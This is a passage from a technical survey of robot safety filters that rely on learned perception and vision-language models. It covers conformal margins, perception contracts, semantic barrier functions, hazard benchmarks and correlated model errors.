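The error terms cover a person whom the sensors detect in slightly the wrong place, but not one they fail to detect. This gap matters more as factories move from simple scanners to learned models. Conventional laser scanners can't distinguish people from other moving objects, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025). The system in that paper uses neural networks to find people, and in some versions individual body parts, in depth-camera images. The robot then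 slows to a speed at which contact would be harmless for the body part concerned. In a screwdriving task, this cut the cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment.

The system saves time by not slowing down for things that aren't people. However, a network that recognises people can mistake a person for a trolley, which a scanner that reacts to everything can't do, and no value of Z_d compensates for that error. Bricher and Müller call their system a feasibility study and stress that nobody has certified it for use.

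### Estimating the margin with conformal prediction

Each of these margins needs an error bound from somewhere. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that derives one from recorded errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. It works as follows:

1. Engineers collect n calibration cases that the model didn't see in training and for which they know the true answer. They record the size of the model's error in each.
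2. They choose δ, the chance of failure that they are willing to accept.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take as the margin the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The coverage statement is then

Pr(the next error is no larger than the margin) ≥ 1 − δ.

With 99 cases and δ = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If these 99 errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of occurrence is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking by size. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95, and so no larger than the margin.

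The method can also supply the scene sets that PURSS needs, with β = 1 − δ. But it doesn't make it easier to demonstrate that a risk is very small. A finite margin requires at least 1/δ − 1 cases, which is 19 for δ = 5% and almost a billion for δ = 10⁻⁹.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a moving machine. Consecutive video frames don't count as separate cases, and cases from one city may not represent another. The margin can also break the assumption, because a robot that keeps further from obstacles sees them from distances that were rare in the calibration data. Engineers can handle consecutive frames by treating each run as one case and recording its largest error. The guarantee then covers a whole run, but they need as many runs as they previously needed frames.

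Coverage is also an average over all conditions. If 5% of cases occur in fog, a margin with 95% coverage could be too small in every one of those cases and large enough in all the others.

If engineers count a missed object as an infinite error, the margin depends on how often the model misses objects. If it misses 1% of them and δ is 5%, the margin is finite, and the misses are part of the 5% that it doesn't cover. If it misses 6%, the 95% margin will usually be infinite and the robot can't move. The coverage statement is true in both cases, but it offers no protection when an object is missed.

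Engineers can apply the method to unfamiliarity instead of distance. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy study filters built on a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next from camera images. They warn that such filters can confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe. Their own filter measures the world model's uncertainty, sets a threshold by conformal prediction, and treats any situation above the threshold as a failure that must be avoided. They report that this prevented failures in three vision-based tasks, in simulation and on real hardware, even when the training data had gaps. Unlike a fixed margin, the filter can avoid situations because the model is uncertain about them, but it still depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong.

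### Contracts between perception and control

A team can also start from the controller, work out how much perception error it tolerates, and use that as the specification for perception. The control engineers then prove that the robot is safe for every error within the specification, and the perception engineers test whether their errors stay within it.

Dean and colleagues derive such a specification from their barrier condition. At a true state x, the error must satisfy

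ε(x) < ½ × max(G/L, (F + α(h))/K).

G measures how strongly the robot's commands can affect h, and F is the rate at which h would change without any command. K and L are the same as before. An error is therefore tolerable if the robot has enough control to correct for it, or if the robot would be safe without doing anything. The factor of a half is there because the contract refers to the true state, while the filter works from an estimate that may itself be off by ε. (For the robot and the wall, L is zero and there is no limit. However poor the measurement, the robot can always back away.)

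The tolerance varies from state to state, so the contract also shows where to collect training data. In Dean and colleagues' simplified model of learning, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training examples. Halving that part takes four times as many examples, which are best collected where the tolerance is tightest. But the contract limits the error at every state, whereas machine-learning theory mostly deals with average error. Dean and colleagues leave that gap for future work.

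Czarnecki gives numbers for a driving contract derived from PURSS:

- **Is something blocking the lane ahead, and how far away is it?** Perception must get the answer right, with the distance correct to 5 cm, all the time and with an error chance of 10⁻⁹.
- **Is it a vehicle or a static object?** Perception must get this right 90% of the time with an error chance of 10⁻⁴, with the distance correct to 25 cm and the speed to 0.5 m/s.

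The requirement for identifying the type of obstacle can be looser because a car can stop for an obstacle without knowing what it is. Unlike a margin, this contract covers missed objects, since a system that overlooks a lorry gives the wrong answer about whether the lane is blocked. But the contract is extremely demanding. The 5 cm limit is half the error that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already called unrealistic at long range, and testing for an error chance of 10⁻⁹ again requires billions of trials. Czarnecki concluded that nobody could yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, and saw its role as anticipating risks further ahead.

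A contract can ignore perception errors that don't affect which actions RSS allows. Hoss and colleagues describe a test based on PURSS that compares the actions RSS allows in the perceived scene with those it allows in a reference scene, recorded by better sensors. Perception fails only if RSS allows an action in the perceived scene that it forbids in the reference scene. For example, reporting a pedestrian moving at 0.1 m/s as standing still is harmless unless it changes what the car may do. The test refines the 2017 paper's definition of a safety-critical miss, which depends only on whether a situation is dangerous.

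However, the tests can never be complete. Hoss and colleagues explain that engineers can't fully specify what a perception system should do except by choosing a training set, because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like. The contract specifies how large the errors may be, but testers still have to decide which streets, weather and people to try the system on.

### Demanding evidence at run time

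A contract relies on tests done beforehand, whereas Certified Control, a design that Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT published in 2021, requires the car to produce evidence during the drive. The main software proposes an action and attaches a certificate containing sensor readings that support it. A much smaller program checks the certificate, and if the check fails, the car brakes. The main software can use any amount of machine learning to find the evidence, but the checker has to be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

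In one version, the certificate is a selection of lidar points that shows the lane ahead is clear. The checker confirms that the points lie far enough away and are spread across the lane without large gaps.

Suppose the neural network misses a stopped lorry. The lidar's light bounces off the lorry, so there are no readings from the road behind it. The main software can't fill that part of the lane with distant points, so the certificate fails and the car brakes, even though the network was completely confident that the road was empty. A margin or a badly calibrated scene set would have let the car keep driving.

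If the certificate passes and the lidar readings are right, the method guarantees that nothing wider than the permitted gap is blocking the lane. With points up to 10 cm apart, a post 8 cm wide could stand between them. The checker must also use the right lane, since points from an empty adjacent lane would pass just as easily. Reflections could still make the lidar readings wrong.

Over-caution here means that certificates fail on a clear road. A wet surface can reflect the lidar's light away from the car, leaving gaps where there is only water. The main software selects the points, so it can leave out returns from falling snow, which would otherwise stop the car every few metres. The risk is that it could also leave out a thin but solid object in the same way.

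The approach suits claims that a simple program can check against raw sensor readings, and the claim that a lane is empty is among the simplest. It is much harder to specify which readings would prove that a green light applies to the car's own lane, or that a person at the kerb intends to wait.

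## How a robot safety filter depends on the model that supplies its constraints

A robot in a kitchen has to follow rules such as "don't carry a full cup over a laptop". Roboticists call this a semantic constraint because it depends on what the objects are as well as where they are. Nobody can list every such rule for homes they have never seen, so newer safety filters get the rules from learned models.

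### From camera images to a corrected movement

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, describe a filter for a robot arm that works in five steps:

1. A camera that measures depth takes 50 to 200 pictures of the scene. Software cuts each picture into objects and merges the views into a 3D map, in which each object is a cloud of points.
2. The software labels each object with the best match from a fixed list of categories.
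3. A large language model, GPT-4o, receives the label and the name of whatever the robot is holding. It answers questions such as whether the held object may pass above the other one, whether the robot should take extra care nearby, and whether the robot may tilt what it holds. The software asks about each spatial relation several times and takes the majority answer.
4. A program turns each unsafe relation into a barrier function. For "above the laptop", it copies the laptop's points to a height beyond the robot's reach and wraps a smooth surface around both sets. The function is negative inside this column and positive outside it.
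5. Forty-five times a second, an optimiser finds the joint speeds closest to the commanded ones that satisfy the barrier condition for every function. Further barrier functions keep the arm from hitting objects or itself.

Suppose someone steers the arm by remote control and tries to carry a full cup across the table, 20 cm above an open laptop. As the cup nears the column of space above the laptop, the filter lowers its maximum approach speed. At the edge, the filter removes only the part of the movement that points into the column. If the person steers diagonally, the cup slides along the edge. If they steer straight at the laptop, the cup stops, because the filter doesn't plan a way around. If the arm is holding a dry sponge instead, the filter lets it pass freely over the laptop.

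### When the laptop is missing or wrong

The optimiser receives only barrier functions, so an error in the earlier steps leaves it with a wrong or missing function.

| Error | What the filter receives | What the robot may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The map doesn't contain the laptop | Nothing about the laptop | Carry the cup over it, or hit it |
| The map puts the laptop 10 cm too far left | A column 10 cm too far left | Carry the cup over the right-hand 10 cm |
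| The software labels the laptop a chopping board | A barrier around its body, but no column above | Carry the cup over it without touching it |
| The label is right, but the language model sees no danger in water above a laptop | The same | The same |

In all four cases, every function that the optimiser receives stays at zero or above, so the filter has no violation to report.

A margin that widens the column by 10 cm on each side can fix only one of the four errors, the misplaced laptop, because the other three leave no column to widen.

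Some wrong labels matter more than others. Brunke and colleagues' system also kept water away from books, so a laptop labelled as a book would happen to stay protected. The language model can't correct the label because its input is the word, not the picture. Mislabelling the held object would do more damage. If the software recorded the full cup as a dry sponge, the water rules would disappear for every object in the room. The map can also go out of date. In the experiments, only the robot moved anything. If somebody pushed the laptop aside after the scan, the column would stay where it was.

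### The theorem and its conditions

As with any control barrier function, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there as long as it moves as its equations predict and always has a command that satisfies every constraint. Because the constraints here can change while the robot is working, an update must also not put the robot outside the safe set.

Guaranteeing that the laptop stays dry also requires that every state in the safe set really is safe, which depends on the map, the labels and the language model's answers.

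*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a filter that corrects a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. A vision-language model names the most dangerous obstacle, a detector finds it, and a program fits an ellipsoid around it. According to the paper's theorem, the robot's gripper will never hit the obstacle, "assuming accurate safety assessment", precise processing of the depth readings, and ellipsoids that fully enclose both the gripper and the obstacle.

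Some of AEGIS's design choices make those assumptions less likely to hold. The software discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre to remove stray readings. If the obstacle is long, those points may include its ends, and the ellipsoid then fails to enclose it. The vision-language model also identifies only one obstacle, so the theorem doesn't cover a second.

Brunke and colleagues treat "don't tilt the cup" as a penalty that the optimiser weighs against following the command, because a strict rule might leave it with no permitted movement. The theorem therefore covers keeping the water away from the space above the laptop but not keeping the cup upright, so the arm could still spill water next to the laptop. The penalty did help in their tests, where the arm's median turning speed was 75% lower with the cup than with the sponge.

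### Testing the controller on its own constraints

Brunke and colleagues tested their filter on a remotely controlled arm in eight combinations of scene and held object. For each method, they recorded five trajectories per combination, 40 in all. The table covers five of these combinations and gives the share of time the robot violated at least one constraint.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Filter for collisions and joint limits | Semantic filter |
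| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The semantic filter also had a 0% violation rate in the other three combinations. But Brunke and colleagues counted violations against the constraints their own system had generated. If the language model had failed to flag the laptop, holding a cup above it would have counted as compliant. The results are good evidence that the optimiser works on a real arm with real delays, but they don't show whether the constraints were right.

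The researchers separately tested the language model, GPT-4o, on more than 50 constraints that people had written down as correct. When asked about one pair of objects at a time, it found 99% of these constraints, but only 60% of its proposals were on the list, so about two in five were unnecessary. When it had to produce the whole set at once, it found 78%, and only 29% of its proposals were on the list.

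Too many rules are safer than too few, though a robot that avoids things for no reason is less useful. The 99% probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers adjusted their prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on validation data. Even a perfect score on 50 test cases would be consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 6%. Neither experiment measured how often the map missed, misplaced or mislabelled an object.

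### Testing the whole pipeline

A fairer test compares the robot's behaviour with what people consider safe, regardless of the constraints its software generated. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) did this for a mobile robot in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*. In their system, CORE, a vision-language model generates rules from the camera image, such as that the area around a wet-floor sign or between traffic cones is off limits. Other software finds those areas in the image, projects them onto a map of the floor, and builds a barrier function from the distance to the nearest boundary.

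The researchers set up 12 simulated tasks in a warehouse, a hospital and outdoors. In half of them, the robot's ordinary controller steered it toward a hazard, such as a working forklift. In the other half, the robot's route was safe. The robot attempted each task five times.

| Where the rules came from | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The researchers, who supplied the correct rules | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
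| The vision-language model, during the run | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| A language model, before the run | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| No semantic rules, only obstacle avoidance | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Ravichandran and colleagues traced each failure to its source. Two of CORE's three failures came from the vision-language model, one came from placing the rules on the map, and none came from the barrier function. In a hospital run, the model listed a bin and a table as obstacles but left out a wet-floor sign visible in its picture. It flagged the sign in the other four runs of that task.

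CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs on a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot. The barrier function again caused none of the failures. In one, CORE wrote a rule that was too cautious, and in the others it got a hazard's location wrong or misdetected an object.

CORE also has a theorem that limits the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe area it failed to detect. To use it, engineers must know a lower limit on the chance that a single look detects an unsafe area. Ravichandran and colleagues aimed for a 10% risk. The model had identified 85% of unsafe areas in a set of test images, but they assumed a detection rate of 75% to be careful. At its top speed of 0.35 m/s, with about 3 seconds per look, the robot gets three looks at a hazard while it covers 4 m.

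The chance of missing a hazard in three looks is 0.25³, or 1.6%, if the looks are independent, but 25% if the model misses the same quarter of hazards every time. This is the problem of common-cause failure again, with repeated looks in place of separate sensors. The researchers acknowledge that assuming independence isn't conservative, and that without this assumption they could certify only 75% of journeys as safe. In the experiments, the model took 4.4 seconds on average, which leaves time for only two complete looks.

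They regard the simulated success rate of about 93% in unsafe tasks as support for the 90% figure, but the support is weak. A robot that failed 15% of the time would do at least as well in roughly one in seven batches of 30 runs, and five attempts at the same task aren't really five separate tests.

### How much of the failure comes from perception

CORE's results suggest that perception and the learned model cause nearly all failures. Results for robot arms are more mixed. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) extended AEGIS to guard the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, and ran it both with camera estimates and with the hazard's exact shape from the simulator. Each version attempted 1,600 tasks next to an object it was supposed to leave alone. Without a filter, the robot disturbed the object in 83.4% of tasks.

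| Parts of the arm that the filter guards | Hazard estimated from images | Exact hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

With the better coverage, perception errors account for about 11 percentage points. The other 14 remain even when the filter is given the exact hazard, so they have other causes. The filter doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the forearm will move when the gripper does. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the software carries out the original, unfiltered command, so the filter gives no protection in the hardest cases.

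(The benchmark is also strict. It counts any displacement of more than about a millimetre, even if the robot didn't touch the object itself. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with moving hazards, the simulator recorded contact in only about half of the filtered runs that counted as collisions.)

When the hazard moved 30 cm during the task, perception mattered less. The collision rate was 46.0% without the filter, 22.4% with the filter using the full camera pipeline, and 18.4% with the filter using the hazard's exact shape and motion. Small position errors did limited harm. In tests with a stationary hazard, the filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions when its ellipsoid was shifted by 25 mm, and 73% when it was shifted by 50 mm. The typical error was about 21 mm.

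In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model made a different kind of error. It produced the same plausible but incorrect name each time, and the filter protected the wrong object. The overall collision rate did not reflect this mistake, since it was 22.44% both with the model's names and with correct ones.

The naming task was also fairly easy because every scene had one designated hazard, and in some cases the model had a short list of names to choose from, whereas a kitchen may contain a dozen hazards or none. Agarwal and Raghunathan tested a real robot arm with a bottle or box in the way. The robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

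Agarwal and Raghunathan's version of AEGIS had a collision rate of 30.75% with stationary hazards. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' theorem, which covers only the gripper and assumes accurate perception, but it gives a sense of how much the complete robot's behaviour can differ from what such a theorem guarantees.

### Learning the safe set from images

Some dangers are hard to express as a region to stay out of. If a robot picks up an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, they will fall out, and no distance between objects describes this well. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, let the robot learn its safe set instead. They train a world model, which compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, called a latent state, and predicts how z will change after an action. People label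 recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to give negative values to failures. The filter then uses a function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over the robot's possible actions. V is negative if the sweets have already spilled, or if they will spill whatever the robot does. When the next action would bring V below a small threshold, the filter replaces it with the safest action it can find.

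Here the learned models supply the equations of motion as well as the constraint, so even a perfect solution for V would guarantee safety only in the world as the model represents it. Nakamura and colleagues say this too, and add that their practical version lacks formal assurances because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong.

The researchers first tested the idea on a simulated car, for which they could calculate the correct answer. In 250 trials that started from positions where a crash was avoidable, the filter that learned from images avoided a crash in 240. A similar filter that received the car's true position avoided one in 246. Learning from images therefore made the filter only slightly less effective in a simple setting with plenty of data.

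Lifting the bag of sweets without a spill was harder. The researchers trained the filter on 1,300 recordings, including 150 spills, and applied it to a robot that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. The robot spilled sweets in about 73% of 15 lifts without the filter and 26% of 15 lifts with it, and three of the four remaining spills were of a single sweet. The filter still worked when the researchers changed the bag's colour, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer than the Skittles bags in the training data. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image software recognised the new bags as similar to the old ones, while the world model couldn't predict how they would move.

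Seo and colleagues built their uncertainty-aware filter for this kind of unfamiliar situation. In one simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the robot failed in 41% of runs with no filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter and 20% with theirs. With their filter, the robot also left 8% of runs unfinished, up from 1%.

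Conformal prediction here guarantees only that most familiar movements will count as familiar, which limits false alarms. The threshold is calibrated on familiar movements, since unfamiliar ones are by definition not in the data, so the guarantee does not limit how often a dangerous, unfamiliar movement will also pass as familiar.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a case where Seo and colleagues' method fails. The method measures uncertainty by how much several learned predictors disagree. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery patch that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. On the patch, the predictors were all wrong in the same way, so the measured uncertainty stayed low and the car crashed.

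Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. When recent predictions have been poor, it considers a wider range of possible next states and plans for the worst of them. They tested it on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and replayed recorded throws in 480 runs across four filters. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many bad throws as the best older filter.

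According to the paper, the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. A theorem bounds how often the real error exceeds the range that the filter considers, but the bound is loose. For a ten-second run on the real arm with the paper's settings, the bound is about 56% of time steps, and it holds with 75% probability. The experiments are much better evidence for the filter than the theorem is.

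A latent filter also has to learn a new V for each new rule. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) instead train a single filter that takes the rule as a sentence. It reduced violations in picking, wiping and stacking tasks, but generalized only partly to rules that were not in its training data, even those of a familiar type.

### How well models recognise physical hazards

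The most important measure for a filter like CORE is how often its model notices a hazard. Ravichandran and colleagues compared several freely available vision-language models on 100 images from their experiments. All were small enough, or nearly small enough, to run on a robot's own computer.

| Model | Unsafe areas correctly identified | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 4.1 s |
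| Qwen3-VL 30B | 73% | 26.6 s |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 2.2 s |
| Llava 34B | 56% | 6.0 s |

The prompt also affected scores, with Gemma 3 27B dropping from 85% to 77% when it didn't have to write out its reasoning. A larger model on a remote server might score higher, but the robot would depend on a network connection. Converting these percentages into hours between missed hazards, the unit a perception target for a car would use, would also require knowing how often hazards turn up and whether repeated looks fail together.

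*HazardArena* (2026) tests robots on pairs of matching scenes, one safe and one dangerous, so that a failure can't be put down to clumsiness. Training a robot only on safe examples made it better at the safe tasks but also more likely to carry out the dangerous ones. When a vision-language model was added as a safety check, the check had the same blind spots as the model. The same patterns appeared on a real robot arm. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) criticises standard safety methods, including control barrier functions, for assuming that somebody has already specified the hazards, which leaves out the errors of perception and language that often cause unsafe behaviour.

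*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, the best-known test of physical common sense. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the report on Google DeepMind's robot models, the second version covers more rare injuries from real accident records and adds generated videos and questions about physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes its three parts. In the first, a model judges how likely and how severe an injury is in a written scenario. In the second, the model receives an image and a rule specific to the robot's body, and must point to places that comply with the rule. The third uses video to test whether the model recognises a developing accident.

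In one example from that paper, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave unsafe answers. A single example can't establish an error rate, and because all three models date from 2025, it is weak evidence about newer ones. The researchers also trained models on examples in which reasoning about a robot's physical limits precedes the answer, and these models did better on the safety tasks than every leading model they tested. However, *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated benchmark for vision-language-action models, reports that more varied training data made robots safer but did not fully eliminate their misunderstandings of what a scene or an instruction meant.

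## Which parts of the RSS argument carry over to robots

Mobileye's safety case for its cars has two parts, the RSS theorem and the argument that perception rarely fails. A robot filter that takes its constraints from learned models needs both too. The theorem's logic carries over well, but most of Mobileye's reasons for trusting perception are weaker in a home.

### RSS at Mobileye's robot company

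When Mobileye agreed to buy Mentee Robotics, it named RSS as a foundation for safe humanoids, but it has since said little about how that would work. In its September 2026 description of its cars and robots, Mobileye tied RSS to "automotive applications" and gave no distances or responses for the humanoid. *Driving the physical AI evolution* refers to "multiple formal safety models" behind Mobileye's systems.

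More of RSS may be carried over to robots, since two of its inventors, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, founded the humanoid robot company Mentee with Lior Wolf. In Calcalist's *Shashua on $900 million Mentee deal*, Shashua says that roads are highly structured and homes are not, while industrial sites are more like roads. He expects to sell humanoids to industry by 2028 and calls home robots "a more distant prospect". Starting with industry also suits the safety argument, because a factory can fix its layout, train its staff and write down its rules.

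### A rule for a full cup

The form of RSS's rules carries over to robots most easily. Each rule pairs a checkable condition with a response. Hasuo compares the condition to a precondition in a proof about a computer program. For a robot carrying a full cup, the condition might be that the arm can still stop before the cup reaches the space above a laptop. The response might be to slow down without tilting the cup and put it down somewhere clear. Checking the condition requires only a distance and a speed, so engineers can verify the checking program thoroughly even if a very large model supplies the laptop's position.

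RSS also expresses its assumptions as numbers that people can argue about. Weast says these numbers set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". A household robot needs similar numbers, such as how far to keep a cup from electronics or how fast to walk with hot soup. If the cup distance is published as 30 cm, an owner who finds it too cautious can object to it, which they couldn't do if it were hidden in a neural network.

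The definitions of misses and ghosts need only a small change to apply to robots. For a robot filter, a safety-critical miss is an error that makes the filter permit an action that the correct constraints would forbid, and a safety-critical ghost is an error that makes it forbid an action that they would permit. Mistaking a laptop for a tablet is neither if the same rule protects both, but mistaking a full cup for an empty one is a miss if the robot is about to carry it over a laptop.

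Robot builders will have to count ghosts (false detections of danger) carefully, because models that look for hazards can find too many. A robot that treated every cable, kitchen appliance or cluttered shelf as dangerous would be useless in a kitchen. *TSHA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising hazards, used a language model to draft the hazards and added a step that rejects speculative ones, to avoid labelling all such objects as dangerous.

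With these definitions, a robot's perception can have its own reliability target, as a Mobileye car's does. The natural unit is probably misses per hazard encounter rather than per hour, since an hour of folding towels involves far fewer hazards than an hour of cooking.

### Whether people agree on what is a hazard

Mobileye can set a perception target because people agree on whether there is a car ahead. People also agree about many household hazards. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) is a benchmark of risks that robots face in homes, workplaces and public settings. Its reviewers accepted 91% of 1,697 draft items on first review, sent the rest to experts for a second review, and removed 3.8% of the total. Two people who scored models' responses agreed 99% of the time.

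Benchmark builders look for clear cases. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), two annotators checked each other's hazard locations, dropped the low-risk ones and kept only those they both accepted. This makes the test fair, but it removes the borderline cases a robot will meet in a real home.

Risk also comes in degrees. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) presents a learned model that scores the risk of moving a cup past various objects. These are its scores for two scenes:

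| Shelf scene | Risk | Kitchen scene | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationery | 0.45 | Fridge | 0.26 |
| Notepad | 0.48 | Monitor | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.53 | Microwave | 0.52 |
| Keyboard | 0.57 | Coffee maker | 0.59 |
| Laptop | 0.62 | Laptop | 0.60 |

A filter needs a cutoff above which something counts as a hazard. With a cutoff of 0.5, the robot must protect the books and the microwave, but with a cutoff of 0.55 it may ignore both. Labelling more data can't determine the correct cutoff, because that depends on how much risk the owner will accept.

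Mobileye separates questions of fact from questions of reasonable risk, which it assigns to driving policy and wants regulators to settle. Whether there is a laptop on the table is a question of fact, like whether there is a car ahead. How close a cup may come to the laptop is a question of reasonable risk. When a vision-language model marks an area as off limits, its output combines the two. If robot builders separate them as Mobileye does, they can test the robot's perception against ground truth and publish the rules about risk as parameters.

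This works only for rules that somebody has written down. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to list every rule, partly because so much depends on context. For example, an uncut blueberry is a good snack for an adult but a choking hazard for a one-year-old.

Some questions have a clear answer that a camera can't supply. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can keep well clear of the pitcher and still pull it off the table. In another example, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Once the cloth is folded, nobody can tell from a picture whether it is clean. Tsai and colleagues want the robot to keep treating the cloth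 as dirty until it has new evidence, even if the cloth is marked "cleaned" in its task record.

### Fifty hazards a day

Suppose a household robot meets 50 hazards a day and its model misses 1 in 1,000. If every miss leads to a violation, the robot breaks a safety rule once every 20 days on average.

Now add a second check with the same miss rate, and let the robot act only if neither check objects. If the two miss independently, they both miss 1 hazard in a million, which means one violation every 20,000 days, or 55 years. If 5% of each check's misses are shared, the chance that both miss a given hazard is about

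0.05 × 0.001 + 0.001² = 0.000051.

At 50 hazards a day, this gives one violation about every 400 days. The second check makes the robot about 20 times safer instead of 1,000 times.

| Checks | Shared misses | Time between violations | Violations per day among 10,000 robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | | 20 days | 500 |
| Two | None | 20,000 days | 0.5 |
| Two | 5% | 400 days | 26 |
| Two | 10% | 200 days | 51 |
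| Two | 53% | 38 days | 266 |

Engineers who certify industrial safety equipment already account for failures that redundant parts share. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a 10% common-cause factor, which they call conservative, for redundant parts. The 53% comes from a measurement of vision-language models described in the next part of this section.

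A violation doesn't always cause harm. If one cup in 100 carried over a laptop spills, a robot with a single check and no other hazards would ruin a laptop about every five and a half years. Some owners might accept that, but nobody would accept the same rate for burns to a child. However, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic. The best model in Ravichandran and colleagues' image test missed 15% of unsafe areas, which would mean seven or eight misses a day if the robot looked only once at each hazard.

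The second check also makes the robot refuse up to twice as many harmless actions, because it now stops when either check rejects an action.

A robot maker has one advantage over Mobileye, because household hazards are common enough to measure joint misses directly. To show with 95% confidence that both checks miss the same hazard no more than once in a million encounters, testers need about 3 million encounters without a joint miss. A thousand robots would meet that many in 60 days. Finding the joint misses would be harder. People would have to search the recordings for hazards independently of the checks, because neither check raises an alarm when both miss.

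### Models that miss the same things

Mobileye's cars have cameras, radar and lidar, which tend to perform poorly in different conditions from one another. According to Mobileye (2026), Mentee's humanoid uses "camera-only sensing". Adding lidar would help it detect obstacles but wouldn't show whether a mug contains coffee. A force sensor in the hand could distinguish a full mug from an empty one by weight, and a thermal camera could detect a hot stove, but no sensor can detect that a guest is allergic to peanuts.

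For most semantic constraints, then, the obvious second check is another vision-language model that receives the same picture. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) measured how much such models' errors overlap by giving 17 models from 8 families about 20,000 questions about images. The errors had an average correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. Their combined vote was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the other models outvoted it.

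If rare hazard misses had a correlation of 0.53, adding a model from another family would extend the time between violations from 20 days to only 38. This estimate may be too pessimistic. The models in Bugaud's test got roughly one question in five wrong, and rare misses may be correlated differently. Some of the correlation probably also comes from questions on which the human annotators disagreed, since these lower every model's score together.

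*Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports more encouraging results. On college-level questions, errors are highly correlated between models with the same architecture but only weakly correlated between models with different architectures. Both sets of results favour choosing the second model from a different family, though they differ on how much this helps. A robot maker would have to measure how often the two models make errors on the same hazards.

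The overlap may arise partly because different models fail to use the same parts of pictures. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of an image that a question was about and recorded how much each model's answer changed. Depending on the model and the test, the blur made almost no difference in 40% to 97% of cases. The six models also tended to be insensitive to the blur on the same images, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 overall and 0.37 between families.

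A failure to detect the blur didn't seem to be the cause. In a group of cases where the models' answers barely shifted, Zhang could detect the blur from their image-processing stages with 72% to 79% accuracy, yet the top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of those cases. Zhang also shows six examples in which three models all gave a wrong answer with more than 99% confidence. A filter that consulted a second model only when the first had low confidence would miss errors like these.

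Poor images can also make several models worse at once. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that take text, images and sound. Heavy visual noise lowered their accuracy by at least 7 percentage points on average. A dim kitchen could be hard for both of a robot's checks, just as spray at night can be hard for both of a car's channels.

Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset, compared with 13% by chance, and 60% of the time on another. More accurate models were more likely to make the same errors. The study tested text models, but a filter like Brunke and colleagues' also uses a text model to judge hazards from the objects' names.

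### Roads repeat themselves

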